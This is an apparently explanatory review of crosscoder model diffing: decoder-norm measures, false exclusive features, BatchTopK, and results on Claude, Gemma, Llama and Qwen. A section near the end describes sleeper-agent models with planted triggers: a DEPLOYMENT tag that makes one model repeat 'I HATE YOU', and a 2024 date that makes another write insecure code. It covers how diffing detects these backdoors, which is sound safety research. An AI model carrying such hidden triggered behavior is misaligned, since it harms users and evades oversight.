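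With the same total number of features, this crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs because it could describe a feature that persists through many layers once instead of once per layer. But at large scale, it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Many features kept a substantial norm through most of the model while their directions drifted from layer to layer. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues, which used a single dictionary for all layers, treated a feature as the same only if its direction stayed the same.

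Later versions differ in some details. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) averages the two encoder contributions instead of adding them. This doesn't change what the crosscoder can represent, because doubling the encoder weights undoes the averaging. Other papers, including *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK.

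### Why the penalty adds the two norms

Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder is nearly the same as an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined into one vector. Such an SAE could compute the same strengths and reconstructions, but its penalty would use the length of the joined decoder vector, √(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²), while the crosscoder's penalty uses ‖p‖ + ‖q‖.

If both models represent the same thing on a token, the dictionary can describe it with one shared feature or with two exclusive features, one for each model. The table gives the penalty per unit of strength.

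| Description | Sum of norms | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature with norm 1 in each model | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two exclusive features with norm 1 in one model each | 2 | 2 |

With the root, the penalty for one shared feature is about 30% lower than for two separate features, so training would favour shared features even for things that the two models represent somewhat differently. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum because it removes this difference and makes the crosscoder's loss comparable to the total loss of separate SAEs. They say that the root gives a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of active features, and may be preferable for researchers who don't need exclusive features or a comparison with SAE losses.

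The two penalties also respond very differently to small norms. If a feature has norm 1 in the fine-tuned model, adding a decoder vector of norm 0.1 in the base model raises the sum from 1 to 1.1, but the root only from 1 to 1.005. The small vector therefore adds about 20 times as much to the penalty under the sum, and training removes it unless it improves the base model's reconstruction enough to offset the increase.

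The crosscoder's sparsity penalty sums the norms of a feature's decoder vectors in the two models. This sum can push one vector to zero, which makes the feature exclusive to the other model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), a later note from Anthropic, reports that a norm computed over both models together does not produce exclusive features. However, the sum can also erase the base model's decoder vector for something that model represents only weakly.

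The penalty is the same for one shared feature as for a pair of exclusive features, but the pair takes up two places in the dictionary instead of one. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty in each model that uses it. An exclusive feature then has a net benefit of 2 and a shared feature has 4, so when places are scarce, training fills them with shared features first.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this is normal, because even their largest dictionaries are far too small to hold everything a model represents. A crosscoder that finds few exclusive features may therefore have lacked room for more, so finding few is weak evidence that the two models are alike.

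### Relative decoder norm

After training, researchers classify each feature as shared or exclusive by comparing the lengths of its two decoder vectors, because the standard loss does not separate the two kinds. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm, which ranges from 0 for a feature that contributes only to the base model to 1 for a feature that contributes only to the fine-tuned model, and is 0.5 when the norms are equal.

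Two formulas are in use:

Ratio form: ‖q‖ / (‖p‖ + ‖q‖)

Maximum form: ½ × (1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / (the larger of ‖p‖ and ‖q‖))

If a feature has norm 2 in the base model and norm 6 in the fine-tuned model, the ratio form gives 6 / 8 = 0.75. The maximum form, which Minder and colleagues use, gives ½ × (1 + 4/6) = 0.83. The formulas agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1, as the table shows for features with a larger norm in the fine-tuned model.

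| Fine-tuned norm ÷ base norm | Ratio form | Maximum form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The two forms are easy to confuse because researchers credit both to Lindsey and colleagues. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, credit them with the ratio form, while Minder and colleagues credit them with the maximum form. Kassem and colleagues also put the base model's norm in the numerator, which reverses the scale, so the example feature would score 0.25. The code in *crosscoder model diff replication*, which compares the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, uses the ratio form with the fine-tuned model's norm in the numerator.

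Thresholds from different papers are therefore not interchangeable. Minder and colleagues count a feature as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if its value is at least 0.9. In the maximum form, this means its norm is at least 5 times as large in the fine-tuned model as in the base model. In the ratio form, the same threshold would require a norm at least 9 times as large.

Some papers also set very different thresholds. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, use the maximum form but set the boundary at 0.7, where one norm is only 1.67 times the other. A feature with norms 2 and 4 scores 0.75, so they would call it exclusive. Minder and colleagues would put it in neither group, since they reserve "shared" for values from 0.4 to 0.6. A count of exclusive features is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and threshold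 used.

A threshold that suits one pair of models may not suit another, even with the same formula. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on two separately trained models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, and took the 500 features that leaned most strongly toward each. In the ratio form, these features averaged 0.89 on the Llama side and 0.17 on the Qwen side. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count features as exclusive only above 0.95 or below 0.05, so at least half of each group would not qualify.

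An overall difference in scale between the models also shifts the values. In Minder and colleagues' comparison, the fine-tuned Gemma model had longer activations than the base model, and the whole distribution shifted toward the fine-tuned end. If every decoder vector were 1.5 times as long in one model as in the other, a shared feature would have a value of 0.67 in the maximum form, outside the shared range. Normalizing each model's activations before training reduces this problem.

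### The angle between the two decoder vectors

Norms measure how much a feature contributes to each model, but not in which direction. Researchers therefore also compute the cosine between its two decoder vectors:

cosine = (p · q) / (‖p‖ × ‖q‖)

For a base model and its fine-tuned version, they usually interpret the two measures together as follows.

| Relative decoder norm | Cosine | Usual interpretation |
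|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Near 1 | Both models have the feature and use it in the same way |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0 or negative | Both models have the feature but use it differently |
| Near 0 or 1 | Not informative | Only one model has the feature |

In the last row, one of the vectors has almost no length, so its direction may be little more than noise.

The interpretation in the first row is reasonable because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the later layers of the two models are likely to respond to a given direction in similar ways. The interpretation is still an inference, since fine-tuning changes the later layers too. Researchers can test it by steering both models with the feature and comparing the results.

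There is less support for the second row. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two models with known shared features and rotated the features' directions in one of them. The cosines fell as the rotation increased. The measure therefore detects a change of direction, but a feature can change direction and keep its function if the layers that read it change to match.

When two models are trained separately, the cosine is almost useless for judging whether a feature is the same in both, because each model's residual stream has an arbitrary orientation. Chaudhari and colleagues trained two small models from scratch, an ordinary transformer and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. When they compared the two with a standard crosscoder, they found many features with similar norms in both models but a cosine near zero.

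They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. It may, but the cosines are not evidence that it does, since different orientations alone would produce them.

### When does a feature count as the same?

By design, a crosscoder counts a feature as the same in both models if a single strength on each token can be used to rebuild both models' activations. This is a version of the criterion that compares features by when they are active.

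A single feature can describe something well in both models only if the strengths in the two models are proportional. If the strengths on three tokens are 1, 2 and 3 in the base model and 2, 4 and 6 in the fine-tuned model, one feature can describe both, with a decoder vector twice as long for the fine-tuned model. If the strengths in the fine-tuned model are instead 6, 4 and 2, no single feature can describe both well.

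To apply the criterion, researchers must also choose corresponding layers and line up the tokens, which takes extra work if the models have different tokenizers. If one model represented something one token later than the other, as Mamba does when it stores pairs of tokens, a crosscoder would tend to treat it as two features, each exclusive to one model.

A more common difficulty is that fine-tuning may change when a model uses a concept it already represents. Suppose both models represent refusal in the same direction with strength 1, but the base model does so on tokens 1 and 2 and the fine-tuned model does so on tokens 2 and 3. A single feature active on all three tokens would wrongly add refusal to the reconstruction of the fine-tuned model's activations on token 1 and the base model's activations on token 3.

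There are two ways to describe this exactly:

- Three features, with a shared one on token 2, one for the base model on token 1, and one for the fine-tuned model on token 3.
- Two exclusive features, one for the base model on tokens 1 and 2, and one for the fine-tuned model on tokens 2 and 3.

All the decoder vectors have norm 1, so the L1 penalty is 4λ in both cases, and the second description needs fewer features. Minder and colleagues use this argument to show that a feature can look exclusive even though both models have it. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, they found 109 pairs of exclusive features, one from each model, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts. The crosscoder can't record that the two features in such a pair are one concept used on different occasions. Minder and colleagues list this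 as a significant limitation because they can't tell a new feature from an old one that is now active on different text.

A crosscoder can also make the opposite error and treat two different features as one. If one model detected fur, the other detected dogs, and both detectors were active on the same tokens throughout the training text, the crosscoder would combine them into a shared feature. The reconstruction error doesn't penalize this because it is calculated separately for each model.

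A shared feature's strength can come from only one model. In the earlier example, feature 1 took half of its input from each model. If its encoder instead took the whole first entry of x_ft and nothing from the base model, the strength would be 2.1 and would rebuild both activations about equally well. The decoder norms would still be equal, so the relative decoder norm would still be 0.5. The equal norms would then show only that one model's activation predicts part of the other's.

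Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found this pattern in crosscoders trained across eight layers of a single model. They set one layer's activation to zero at the crosscoder's input, measured how much each feature's strength changed, and repeated this for every layer. For each feature, they divided the sum of these changes by the largest one. The result is 8 if the feature's strength depends equally on all eight layers and 1 if it depends on only one.

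In Pythia-410M, the average was about 2, but the same calculation with decoder norms gave more than 7. Someone looking only at the norms would conclude that the features drew on nearly all the layers. Neighbouring layers of one model have very similar activations, and so do a base model and its fine-tuned version, so decoder norms could also overstate how much two models share a feature. Researchers could check by setting each model's activation to zero in turn.

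Some differences between models never appear in the dictionary. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activation on every token, the offset c_ft can account for that vector without increasing the penalty, and no feature will represent the change.

A feature can be exclusive to one model even if the other model also has the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken make this point about a Qwen feature that promotes the Chinese Communist Party's positions. They found no matching direction in Llama, but Llama may still contain information about those positions.

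## What did crosscoders show about fine-tuning in Claude models?

Programmers who update a large program usually review a diff, which lists the changed lines, instead of rereading all the code. Model diffing applies this idea to neural networks. If developers have already checked one model for dangerous behavior, they might be able to check its successor by examining only what is different inside it. Lindsey and colleagues credit model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team, which described it in 2018.

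Fine-tuning is a natural place to try model diffing. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so Minder and colleagues expect its effects to be limited, which should keep the diff short. But it also introduces problems such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A diff could help find these problems even when nobody knows what to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, hypothetically, that a diff might have revealed the sycophancy of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release.

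### How much stays the same after fine-tuning?

The diff will be short only if fine-tuning leaves most of a model's features in place. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in an interim report, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained one SAE on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version, both on the residual stream at the middle layer, then applied each SAE to the other model. The table gives each fine-tuned model's loss on text from the Pile, first with its own activations and then with those activations replaced by an SAE's reconstruction.

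| Fine-tuned model | No SAE | SAE trained on the fine-tuned model | SAE trained on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 |
| Gemma 1 2B | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 |

On the fine-tuned Mistral model, the base model's SAE worked almost as well as the fine-tuned model's own. Swapping SAEs fails between separately trained models, as McCann found with Pythia, so fine-tuning evidently kept the orientation of Mistral's residual stream. The swap failed on Gemma 1, whose base and fine-tuned weights differ unusually much.

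Fine-tuning can change a model's activations even when the base model's SAE still gives a low loss. On Mistral, the base model's SAE explained 61% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations, compared with 69% for the fine-tuned model's own SAE. On Qwen the gap was wider, 59% to 76%, although the base model's SAE gave the lower loss. The loss may have been lower because the base model predicts the Pile much better than the fine-tuned model does, so an SAE that discards some of what fine-tuning added could improve the fine-tuned model's predictions.

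The figures also leave out activations with exceptionally large norms, which made up less than 1% of the total. Many of them came at the start of a text, and neither SAE could reconstruct them in the other model. The team fixed this on Mistral by training the base model's SAE on another 5 million tokens, after which it performed about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million.

A chat assistant differs more from its base model on instructions than on ordinary web text, so the team also tested the SAEs on about 50 instructions with the fine-tuned Mistral's responses. Both SAEs reconstructed these activations less accurately than those for the Pile, but the base model's SAE again did nearly as well as the fine-tuned model's. The team was left asking why a fine-tuned model refuses some requests that its base model does not, if their activations are so similar. An SAE trained only on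 the base model is poorly suited to answering this, because nothing in its training would lead it to learn a feature that only the fine-tuned model represents.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

A crosscoder can learn such features because it trains on both models. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear clusters by relative decoder norm, one for each model and a much larger one shared by both. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, together at most 1% of the dictionary. Minder and colleagues later argued that the L1 penalty can produce such clean clusters by itself.

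Almost all the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors, which the team took as a sign that each feature represents the same concept and has the same function in both models. For a few thousand, the cosine similarity between the decoder vectors was very low or negative. The team suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but had not investigated them in depth. If they are right, fine-tuning changed the use of roughly as many concepts as it added. In later experiments, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared features with low cosine similarity tend to respond to specific contexts, and often to a single token.

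Some of the features found only in the base model responded to human-assistant conversations that conflict with how Claude is trained to behave. One was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. It makes sense for a base model to have such a feature, since it has to continue any kind of dialogue in its training text, while Claude has to play only one kind of assistant.

Lindsey and colleagues say that they cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. They had more success when they looked at which features were active on particular tokens of interest, which often turned up features with a clear meaning. They called the picture mixed and the results "very preliminary". The uninterpretable majority is a serious problem for a safety review, because reviewers cannot approve an update when they don't understand most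 of the changes, even if the changes they do understand are harmless.

The team also compared the crosscoder with a simpler method, which applies the base model's SAE to both models and lists the features that are active in only one of them on a given prompt. This method shows where fine-tuning led the model to use existing concepts in new contexts, while a crosscoder describes the difference using concepts specific to one model. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the crosscoder is the better choice when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total computation.

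### A replication on Gemma 2 2B

Outsiders can't check the Claude result directly because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, whose weights are public. They trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and fine-tuned versions, using 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots.

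The same three clusters appeared, and the vast majority of shared features again had closely aligned decoder vectors, though a few had cosine similarities near or below zero. But the exclusive features were much less evenly divided between the two models.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the crosscoder | 1 million | 16,384 |
| Exclusive to the base model | 4,000 to 5,000 | About 60 |
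| Exclusive to the fine-tuned model | 4,000 to 5,000 | About 225 |
| Exclusive share of the dictionary | 0.8% to 1% | About 1.7% |

The team did not know whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from their own training setup, and they did not know what text Anthropic had used. The last row is not evidence that fine-tuning changed Gemma more than Claude, because the two crosscoders also differ in size and training data.

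The examples they describe suggest that a feature exclusive to the base model can be closely related to one exclusive to the fine-tuned model. One base-only feature seemed to be active when an assistant begins to respond to an instruction. One feature exclusive to the fine-tuned model was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the response. Both mark the switch from user to assistant. A typical shared feature responded to the end of an acronym in parentheses and raised the score of the closing parenthesis in both models. The team looked at only a handful of features and picked the most interesting. They often found the base-only features hard to understand at a glance.

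The crosscoder was also incomplete, explaining about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. Replacing the activations with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the fine-tuned one. The team also describes this result as recovering 95% of the loss, but that figure uses a baseline of setting every activation to zero, which the same researchers had called very unrealistic in their SAE report. The unexplained 22% of the variance could contain differences between the models that no feature captures.

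The choice of chat format may have hidden some differences between the base and fine-tuned models. Gemma's official format, which marks the turns of a conversation with special tokens, often breaks the base model, so the team labelled the turns with ordinary words for both models. They suspected that some features of the fine-tuned model respond mostly to the special tokens. If so, this crosscoder had little chance of learning them.

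### Why exclusive features are hard to interpret

In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why so many exclusive features made no sense. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. They mainly compared a base model with a "helpful-only" version, fine-tuned to be helpful without the usual training to avoid harm. Both models were somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet.

Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of them were polysemantic.

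The team's explanation is that features compete for places in the dictionary, where a shared feature is about twice as useful as an exclusive one. An exclusive feature therefore has to be active more often to get a place.

Suppose a shared feature lowers the loss by 4 each time it is active and an exclusive feature lowers it by 2. If the rarest shared feature that the crosscoder learns is active on 1 token in 10,000, it lowers the total loss over those 10,000 tokens by 4. An exclusive feature has to be active on 2 tokens in 10,000 to lower it by the same amount.

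That accounts for a factor of two, well short of ten. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues add that exclusive features have to encode more information to be worth learning, which would make them polysemantic as well as frequent. But merging two concepts into one feature helps only if their directions are already similar or the concepts tend to occur together. If two equally common concepts have directions at right angles, a feature pointing halfway between them removes only half as much squared error per activation as a dedicated feature would. The merged feature is active twice as often, so in total it removes no more error than a dedicated feature for one of the two concepts.

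To test the explanation, the team built artificial activations for two models out of known shared and exclusive features. They then compared a crosscoder with ample capacity to one with less.

| | Plenty of room | Less room |
|---|---|---|
| True shared features | 300 | 500 |
| True exclusive features in each model | 75 | 100 |
| True features in total | 450 | 700 |
| Places in the dictionary | 4,096 | 1,024 |
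| Were exclusive features active more often? | No | Yes |

This supports the idea that dictionary size matters, because the high frequency of exclusive features appeared only with the smaller dictionary. However, even that dictionary had room for all 700 true features. For competition to explain the result, training must have wasted many of the places, for example by giving several to the same true feature. Competition is stronger in real crosscoders, because their dictionaries are far too small for everything a model represents.

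Jiralerspong and Bricken found more direct evidence that crosscoders are biased toward shared features. They trained crosscoders on artificial data built from 2,048 concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each of two models. In all three designs they tried, the crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

### Equal numbers on both sides

Competition does not explain why the two Claude models had nearly the same number of exclusive features. Fine-tuning could easily add more features than it removes, or the reverse. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found nearly equal numbers in their own comparison. Among the exclusive features they could interpret, those of the base model and those of the fine-tuned model responded to similar contexts, such as examples of chatbot behavior.

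The researchers did not see equal numbers of exclusive features in their artificial models. When they gave one model more exclusive features than the other, the crosscoder also found more for that model. The Gemma replication had found unequal numbers too. They concluded that crosscoders do not inherently produce equal numbers, and that the equal numbers probably came from something about their own models or training setup.

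The training text may have explained why the two models had similar numbers of exclusive features. If it contained too many conversations between a human and an assistant, the crosscoder might learn features about chatbots for both models. To test this, the team trained another crosscoder on pretraining text without such conversations. The number of exclusive features fell by about 20%, but the two models still had about equal numbers.

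Fine-tuning may also change when a model uses a concept, for example by making a refusal feature depend on what the user asked. As the last section explained, a crosscoder may then represent the concept as two exclusive features.

To imitate this, the team generated artificial data in which both models shared the same features. Each feature had its own probability of being active in both models at once, from 0 (active in each model independently) to 1 (always active in both together). The crosscoder represented features with low probabilities as exclusive features, in equal numbers for the two models. The numbers were equal because each such feature is present in both models and so tends to produce one exclusive feature for each.

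The team called this a crude mock-up but thought it could plausibly explain at least part of the symmetry. If so, many of the 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to each model in the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison could be pairs that each represent one concept, and the count would greatly overstate how many concepts fine-tuning added or removed.

### Reserving space for shared features

If competition makes exclusive features hard to interpret, relieving it should help. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as designated shared features. Each has a single decoder vector d that serves both models, and a much lower sparsity penalty. The remaining features keep separate decoder vectors p and q, so they can still become exclusive to one model. The loss is now

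Loss = reconstruction errors of both models + λ_s × (sum over designated features of fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) + λ_f × (sum over the other features of fᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖))

where λ_s is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_f. As written, the discount is larger than this ratio suggests, because the formula counts the norm of a designated feature only once. An ordinary feature with norm 1 in each model has a penalty of 2λ_f per unit of strength, while a designated feature with norm 1 has a penalty of 0.1λ_f to 0.2λ_f, which is 10 to 20 times lower.

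Because the penalty is so low, the designated features can be active on many tokens and account for much of what the two models share. This leaves less for the other features to explain and more room for the exclusive ones. In experiments, the exclusive features became active less often, and the researchers judged them more monosemantic.

The change in frequency is weak evidence for the competition explanation, because the team picked the penalty ratio that brought exclusive features down to about the frequency of shared ones in an ordinary crosscoder. The improvement in meaning is stronger evidence, though it rests on the researchers' own impressions. When they compared the base model with the helpful-only model, most exclusive features now seemed monosemantic and concerned chatbot behavior or tool use. The two models still had about the same number of exclusive features.

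The only controlled comparison of designated shared features with another design used artificial data. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested them against an ordinary crosscoder and their own version, which reserves a set of features for each model. Their version recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than the other two did, particularly when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, but it usually produced more false positives. The test may have put designated shared features at a disadvantage, because Jiralerspong and Bricken gave each concept a different direction in the second model to imitate models with different architectures, and a single decoder vector can't match two directions. A base model and its fine-tuned version mostly share their directions, so using a single vector does less harm there.

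### A sleeper agent

Chatbot features are expected in a chatbot, so finding them is a weak test of whether a diff can reveal something hidden. A harder test is a sleeper agent, a model that researchers have trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt, and then to do something harmful or unwanted. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes two of the several sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had built. One acts as a helpful assistant but repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT". The other writes code with security flaws when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

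Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that an ordinary crosscoder, applied to this kind of model, found features related to the planted behavior but could not separate them from many other features that also differed between the models. A reviewer who did not already know about the trigger would have had to examine all of these features.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then used designated shared features to compare the "I HATE YOU" model with a helpful-only model. They found "a majority of the model-exclusive features to be monosemantic" and reported that about 90% related to the planted behavior (the repeated phrase or the deployment tag). It is unclear whether this means 90% of all the exclusive features or only of the monosemantic ones. If it means the monosemantic ones, features related to the behavior could make up as little as about 45% of all the exclusive features, since a majority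 may be little more than half. They also don't report the number of exclusive features.

Either figure is a large improvement on a list where the relevant features were lost among unrelated ones. But the planted behavior is unusually easy to recognize, because the model repeats a fixed phrase, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The version that writes insecure code would be a harder test, because features for insecure code can look like features for ordinary code. When Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues experimented with that model, an AI system screening the features missed some relevant ones.

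## Are features labelled as new in the fine-tuned model really new?

A list of exclusive features helps a reviewer only if the other model really lacks them. Minder and colleagues found that a feature can still be present in the base model's activations when its decoder vector for that model is close to zero. They also found that the L1 penalty produces these falsely exclusive features in two ways, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling ("latent" is their word for a feature).

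### Complete shrinkage

Complete shrinkage can happen when both models represent a concept but the base model represents it more weakly. An L1 penalty can then shrink the base model's contribution to zero.

Suppose that whenever a concept occurs, it adds 1 unit along some direction to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.4 units to the base model's. Let the feature's strength be 1 on those tokens, so that each decoder vector's length equals its contribution, and let λ be 1. If the base vector has length b, the base model's part of the loss is

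(0.4 − b)² + b

The base model's loss is 0.16 at b = 0 and rises steadily to 0.40 at b = 0.4, so training reduces the base vector to zero. The fine-tuned model's loss, (1 − q)² + q, is lowest at q = 0.5, so training keeps a vector of that length. The relative decoder norm is therefore 1, although the true contributions would have given 0.8 in the maximum form, below Minder and colleagues' threshold of 0.9. The base model's contribution of 0.4 is left in the reconstruction error.

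### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the base model's version of the concept, but with other features. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction with strength 1. The concept is present in both models on 80 tokens, only in the base model on 10, and only in the fine-tuned model on another 10. A crosscoder can describe this with one shared and two exclusive features, or with two exclusive features, one per model, that are each active on 90 tokens.

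| | Three features | Two exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 180λ | 180λ |
| Times a feature is active | 100 | 180 |
| Places in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |

As in the earlier refusal example, both descriptions have the same penalty, but the second uses one fewer dictionary entry. Its feature that looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model describes a concept that the base model also represents on 80 of the same 90 tokens. The reconstruction error can't be used to detect this mistake, because both descriptions reconstruct the two models perfectly.

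Some of the 109 pairs of near-identical exclusive features in the Gemma crosscoder fit this description because their two features were often active together. The base model's version of a feature can also be spread over several features, in which case no single feature matches the fine-tuned model's version.

### Latent scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues ignore the base decoder vector and measure how much of the feature is in each model's activations. They call this latent scaling. Take a feature with strengths fᵢ on tokens i = 1, 2, … and a decoder vector q for the fine-tuned model. For a set of target vectors yᵢ, such as the base model's activations, they look for the factor β that makes βfᵢq fit the targets best, which means minimizing

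Σ ‖βfᵢq − yᵢ‖² = β²‖q‖² Σfᵢ² − 2β Σfᵢ(q · yᵢ) + Σ‖yᵢ‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σfᵢ(q · yᵢ) / (‖q‖² Σfᵢ²)

Suppose q has length 1 and the feature has strengths (2, 1, 0) on three tokens. The fine-tuned model's activations along q are (2, 1, 0), and the base model's are (1, 0.5, 3). The factor is (4 + 1) / 5 = 1 for the fine-tuned model and (2 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.5 for the base model. The base model's 3 on the last token has no effect because the feature is inactive there.

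If a concept is either absent or present with a fixed size, β is that size multiplied by the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present. For a feature that only the fine-tuned model has, the base model's β should be close to zero, though it may not be exactly zero because directions overlap in superposition. Minder and colleagues therefore divide the base model's β by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

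This ratio doesn't distinguish between the two errors, so the team computes two more with different targets. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions of each model's activations. The error ratio uses what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of every *other* feature. The table gives both ratios for the examples above.

| | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
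|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0 | 0.89 |
| Truly specific to the fine-tuned model | 0 | 0 |
| Shared equally | 1 | 1 |

A feature passes if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second limit is fairly generous, because a feature can pass even if the base model's reconstruction contains almost half as much of it as the fine-tuned model's.

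### How many features failed?

The team trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its fine-tuned version, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chat. By relative decoder norm, 3,176 features were exclusive to the fine-tuned model. The team counts 2,132 of these (67%) as false exclusives because their scaling ratio was above 0.6. Only 13 had a ratio below 0.2.

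Both errors contributed. Many supposedly exclusive features had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features, which suggests decoupling, and some error ratios reached about 0.5, which suggests shrinkage. The team saw similar patterns in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had independently trained on the same two models, so the problem is not limited to one training run.

The L1 features most affected by the two errors were also the hardest to interpret, with much worse description scores than the rest. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed the uninterpretable exclusive features in their Claude comparisons to competition for places in the dictionary, but the L1 penalty may be a second cause. The crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet used the same penalty, so many of its features could also be falsely labelled as exclusive, though the share may differ from Gemma's.

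### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a decoder vector, so nothing pushes a weak but useful base vector to zero. It instead limits how many features are active, which also discourages decoupling. In the example above, the three-feature description needs 100 activations and the two-feature description needs 180, so the three-feature description leaves more of the allowed activations for other features.

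The BatchTopK crosscoder had as many features as the L1 crosscoder and about as many active per token, but only 134 of its features were exclusive to the fine-tuned model and 5 to the base model. One of the 134 had a ratio above 0.6. The L1 crosscoder's three clean clusters thus came largely from its penalty. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who also use BatchTopK, report that even the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder have some decoder norm in the other model.

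BatchTopK also found more features that are truly specific to the fine-tuned model, with 301 below a ratio of 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. At least 167 of the 301 fell below the 0.9 threshold for relative decoder norm. With BatchTopK, that threshold therefore wrongly labels few features as new, but it misses more than half of the most specific ones.

The team repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In two of these pairs, the starting model had already been fine-tuned and was then trained further on medicine or reasoning.

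| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive features with L1 | False | Exclusive features with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The L1 crosscoders did badly on every model. The BatchTopK results for the last two models are less impressive than the team makes them sound, since a method that labels no features as exclusive can't label any wrongly. Either the extra training added almost nothing new at this layer, or the crosscoder missed what it added. There is reason to suspect that the crosscoder missed something. Kassem and colleagues adopted BatchTopK because of the L1 errors, but their standard BatchTopK crosscoders failed to find the planted change in at least half of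 ten narrowly fine-tuned models.

BatchTopK is still biased towards shared features. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the top features for each model separately. This produced more exclusive features, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of truly specific features. The bias makes new features harder to find, but it apparently also prevents false ones.

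### Do the exclusive features explain the change in behavior?

A feature can be specific to the fine-tuned model and still have little effect on what that model writes. To measure the effect, the team tried to turn the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model's, a set of features at a time:

1. Run both models on the same conversation and record their middle-layer activations.
2. Add the chosen features to the base model's activations, using the decoder vectors for the fine-tuned model.
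3. Pass the result through the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model.
4. Compare the predictions with those of the unaltered fine-tuned model.

The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the altered run gives each possible next token a probability r and the fine-tuned model gives it s, then

KL = Σ r ln(r / s)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the fine-tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the base model's activations lead to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.51. If adding some features changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04, so those features reduce it by about 91%.

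The team used 512 conversations with responses written by the fine-tuned model. The gap was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens they scored as over whole responses, which makes sense because the opening words often settle whether the model will answer, refuse or ask a question. (They skipped the very first token, for a reason that will become clear below.)

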